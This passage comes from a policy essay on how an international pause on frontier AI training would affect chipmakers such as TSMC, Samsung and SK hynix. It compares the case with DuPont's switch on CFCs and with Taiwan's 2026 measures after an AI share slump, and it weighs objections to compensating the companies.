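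DuPont knew of substitutes for CFCs, but they cost too much to compete while CFCs were legal, and in the early 1980s the company stopped funding research on them. In 1985 British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. The industry's lobbyists came to expect strict American rules unless companies acted first. In 1986 two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly damage the ozone layer, and that September the company publicly supported international limits.

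A worldwide limit on CFCs would make customers buy the substitutes, which DuPont expected to sell at five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs. Customers could afford this because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or an air conditioner, so they paid for DuPont's change of position mostly without noticing.

DuPont also sought to dilute the rules. It wanted 20 to 30 years for the change, while the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted ten. It preferred the treaty, which required a 50% cut, to faster American rules, and it made its support conditional on assurances that European rivals would gain no advantage. In March 1988, within a week of a report that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

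The bargain turned out worse than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies switched to cleaning methods that needed no CFC-like chemical. Congress taxed some of the extra profit from scarce CFCs and later restricted several of the substitutes. Falkner (2005) asks whether companies had a "hegemonic" influence over ozone policy. DuPont's losses suggest that it did not have that much influence, although it did much to make the treaty possible.

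The chipmakers have no obvious substitute to sell. The closest would be an AI processor that lets others verify where it is or what it is running. If an agreement let buyers use only such chips, the first companies able to supply them would profit, but Nvidia and other designers would probably keep most of the gain.

Scarcity might help the chipmakers more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a memory maker sells 100 chips at 10 each and each chip costs 4 to make, so its profit is 600. If a worldwide limit cuts its sales to 80 and the shortage raises the price to 12, its profit rises to 640. If the pause also reduces demand so that the price stays at 10, its profit falls to 480. A limit on production alone could therefore benefit Samsung and SK hynix, while a limit on both production and use would hurt them. Both companies already know that scarcity can be profitable, since they pleaded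 guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing memory prices.

DuPont found it easier to accept a limit because its old business was barely profitable. The chip companies are very profitable in 2026. A deal like DuPont's is more likely after a long slump, when they might see a shared limit on output as a rescue.

### What Taiwan offered when AI shares fell

Taiwan's government had a small preview of an AI slump in November 2026, when AI shares fell and the island's main share index dropped 6.2% on 20 November and 17.5% over the week. Newtalk's *Cabinet to meet tomorrow over share slump* (2026, in Chinese) attributed the drop to a fall on Wall Street, doubts about the returns on AI, possible new export controls and a change of leadership at Nvidia, among other causes. The next day, Taiwan's finance ministry put the prospect of stricter American AI rules first in its own list of causes.

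The government acted within a day. According to Kao Yi-fan's *Premier gives four instructions after share slump* (2026, in Chinese), Premier Cho Jung-tai told the finance ministry to strengthen corporate financing, credit guarantees and the National Stabilisation Fund, which buys shares in a crisis. The economics ministry then said, without naming a sum, that it would watch bank lending and the flow of funds to industry, and would strengthen financing and credit guarantees to help keep companies' funding stable.

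In the same statement, the economics ministry said that eight leading business associations had seen no effect on orders or operations. i-Media's *Regulator bans short selling again to rescue Taiwan shares* (2026, in Chinese) reports both this and the stock market measures. The regulator banned investors from selling borrowed shares below the previous day's closing price and encouraged companies to buy back their own shares. The stabilisation fund had been buying since 6 November.

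On 23 November Cho met representatives of finance, technology and industry. Hsieh Li-hui's *Premier responds positively on enlarging the stabilisation fund* (2026, in Chinese) reports that Cho spoke of orders stretching to 2029 and promised more public investment in AI. He wanted the financing help to reach small and medium-sized companies in particular. He also asked business associations to speak up more, so that investors would hear from companies as well as the government.

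None of this compensated TSMC. Share purchases help investors who want to sell, but they don't replace lost orders. The fund is worth about $15 billion, less than 1% of TSMC's market value at that week's closing price. A credit guarantee helps companies that banks are reluctant to lend to, and TSMC is hardly one of them. Its smaller suppliers would benefit much more. On 30 November the head of Taiwan's financial regulator told legislators that the market measures were temporary, according to a Thai-language report by the news agency InfoQuest (2026).

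Taiwan could still offer such help quickly in a pause, because it already has a loan guarantee programme. Under the $250 billion programme, which accompanied Taiwan's trade agreement with Washington, the state would cover up to half of each loan (Taipei Times, 2026). By June the programme had raised only a first $1.375 billion, of which $800 million came from the National Development Fund and the rest from 15 banks, according to the Central News Agency's *First round of US investment guarantees raises $1.375 billion* (2026, in Chinese).

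South Korean officials responded to an earlier fall in chip shares mainly with reassurance. In July the budget minister, Park Hong-keun, said the government did not expect the chip boom to end suddenly, according to Financial News' *The Semiconductor Boom Will Not Cool Off Suddenly* (2026). But Seoul could also enlarge existing programmes. The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Kim Junggwan* describes a package that includes 1 trillion won for on-device AI chips, which run models inside a phone, car or appliance. A halt on frontier training would not affect these chips, so more funding for them could partly compensate Korean industry without undermining the halt.

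### Objections

Companies that have just reported record profits will struggle to persuade voters that they need public money. At the start of November Yeh Chun-hsien, the planning minister who sits on TSMC's board, said that Taiwan's hardware companies had no trouble with orders or cash, according to the Central News Agency's *Any AI shock to Taiwan would be brief, says Yeh* (2026, in Chinese). He was trying to calm investors, but opponents of compensation could quote him.

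High profits would not defeat a legal claim, since the German court considered what the nuclear companies had lost, not how wealthy they were. But high profits do weaken a political claim, and the chip companies would mostly have to rely on politics. They could make a better case for their workers and suppliers than for their shareholders, and their case would be stronger a year into a pause than on the day it began.

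Payment may also invite further demands. If Taipei paid TSMC, server makers, packaging companies and data-centre builders would want the same. Companies that expected compensation might rush to build plants before the pause so that they could claim for them later. A government could limit this by setting an early cut-off date for qualifying investments and by requiring companies that take the money to give up all further claims, as Germany did with its nuclear companies. RWE's coal payment is somewhat reassuring, because it stayed at €2.6 billion when the company later agreed to stop burning lignite in 2030 instead of 2038.

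A more basic objection is that the calculation treats a pause purely as a loss. Executives who believed that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe might hold back, or even support the pause. DuPont said that science alone had changed its mind about CFCs. Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, wrote that the company had followed the best available evidence, and one of its managers told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effect in the week of the final decision. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that DuPont had already staked its future on the substitutes two years earlier. The scientists' findings were real, but by the time they persuaded DuPont, the company had less to lose by acting on them.

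Self-interest could also lead a company to support a pause if the danger were large enough. Suppose the company in the first example is worth 2,000. A pause that costs it 100 pays for itself if it lowers the chance of losing the company by 5 percentage points. Each company would still prefer that the others bear the cost, which is one reason to want a binding agreement rather than voluntary restraint.

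Even a smaller reduction in risk would affect which course the company should choose, because exemptions, unlike payments, weaken the pause. If dilution saves 60% of the cost but also removes 60% of the protection, a company that cared only about its own value would do better to ask for money and leave the rule alone once the full pause lowers the chance of ruin by more than 3 percentage points.
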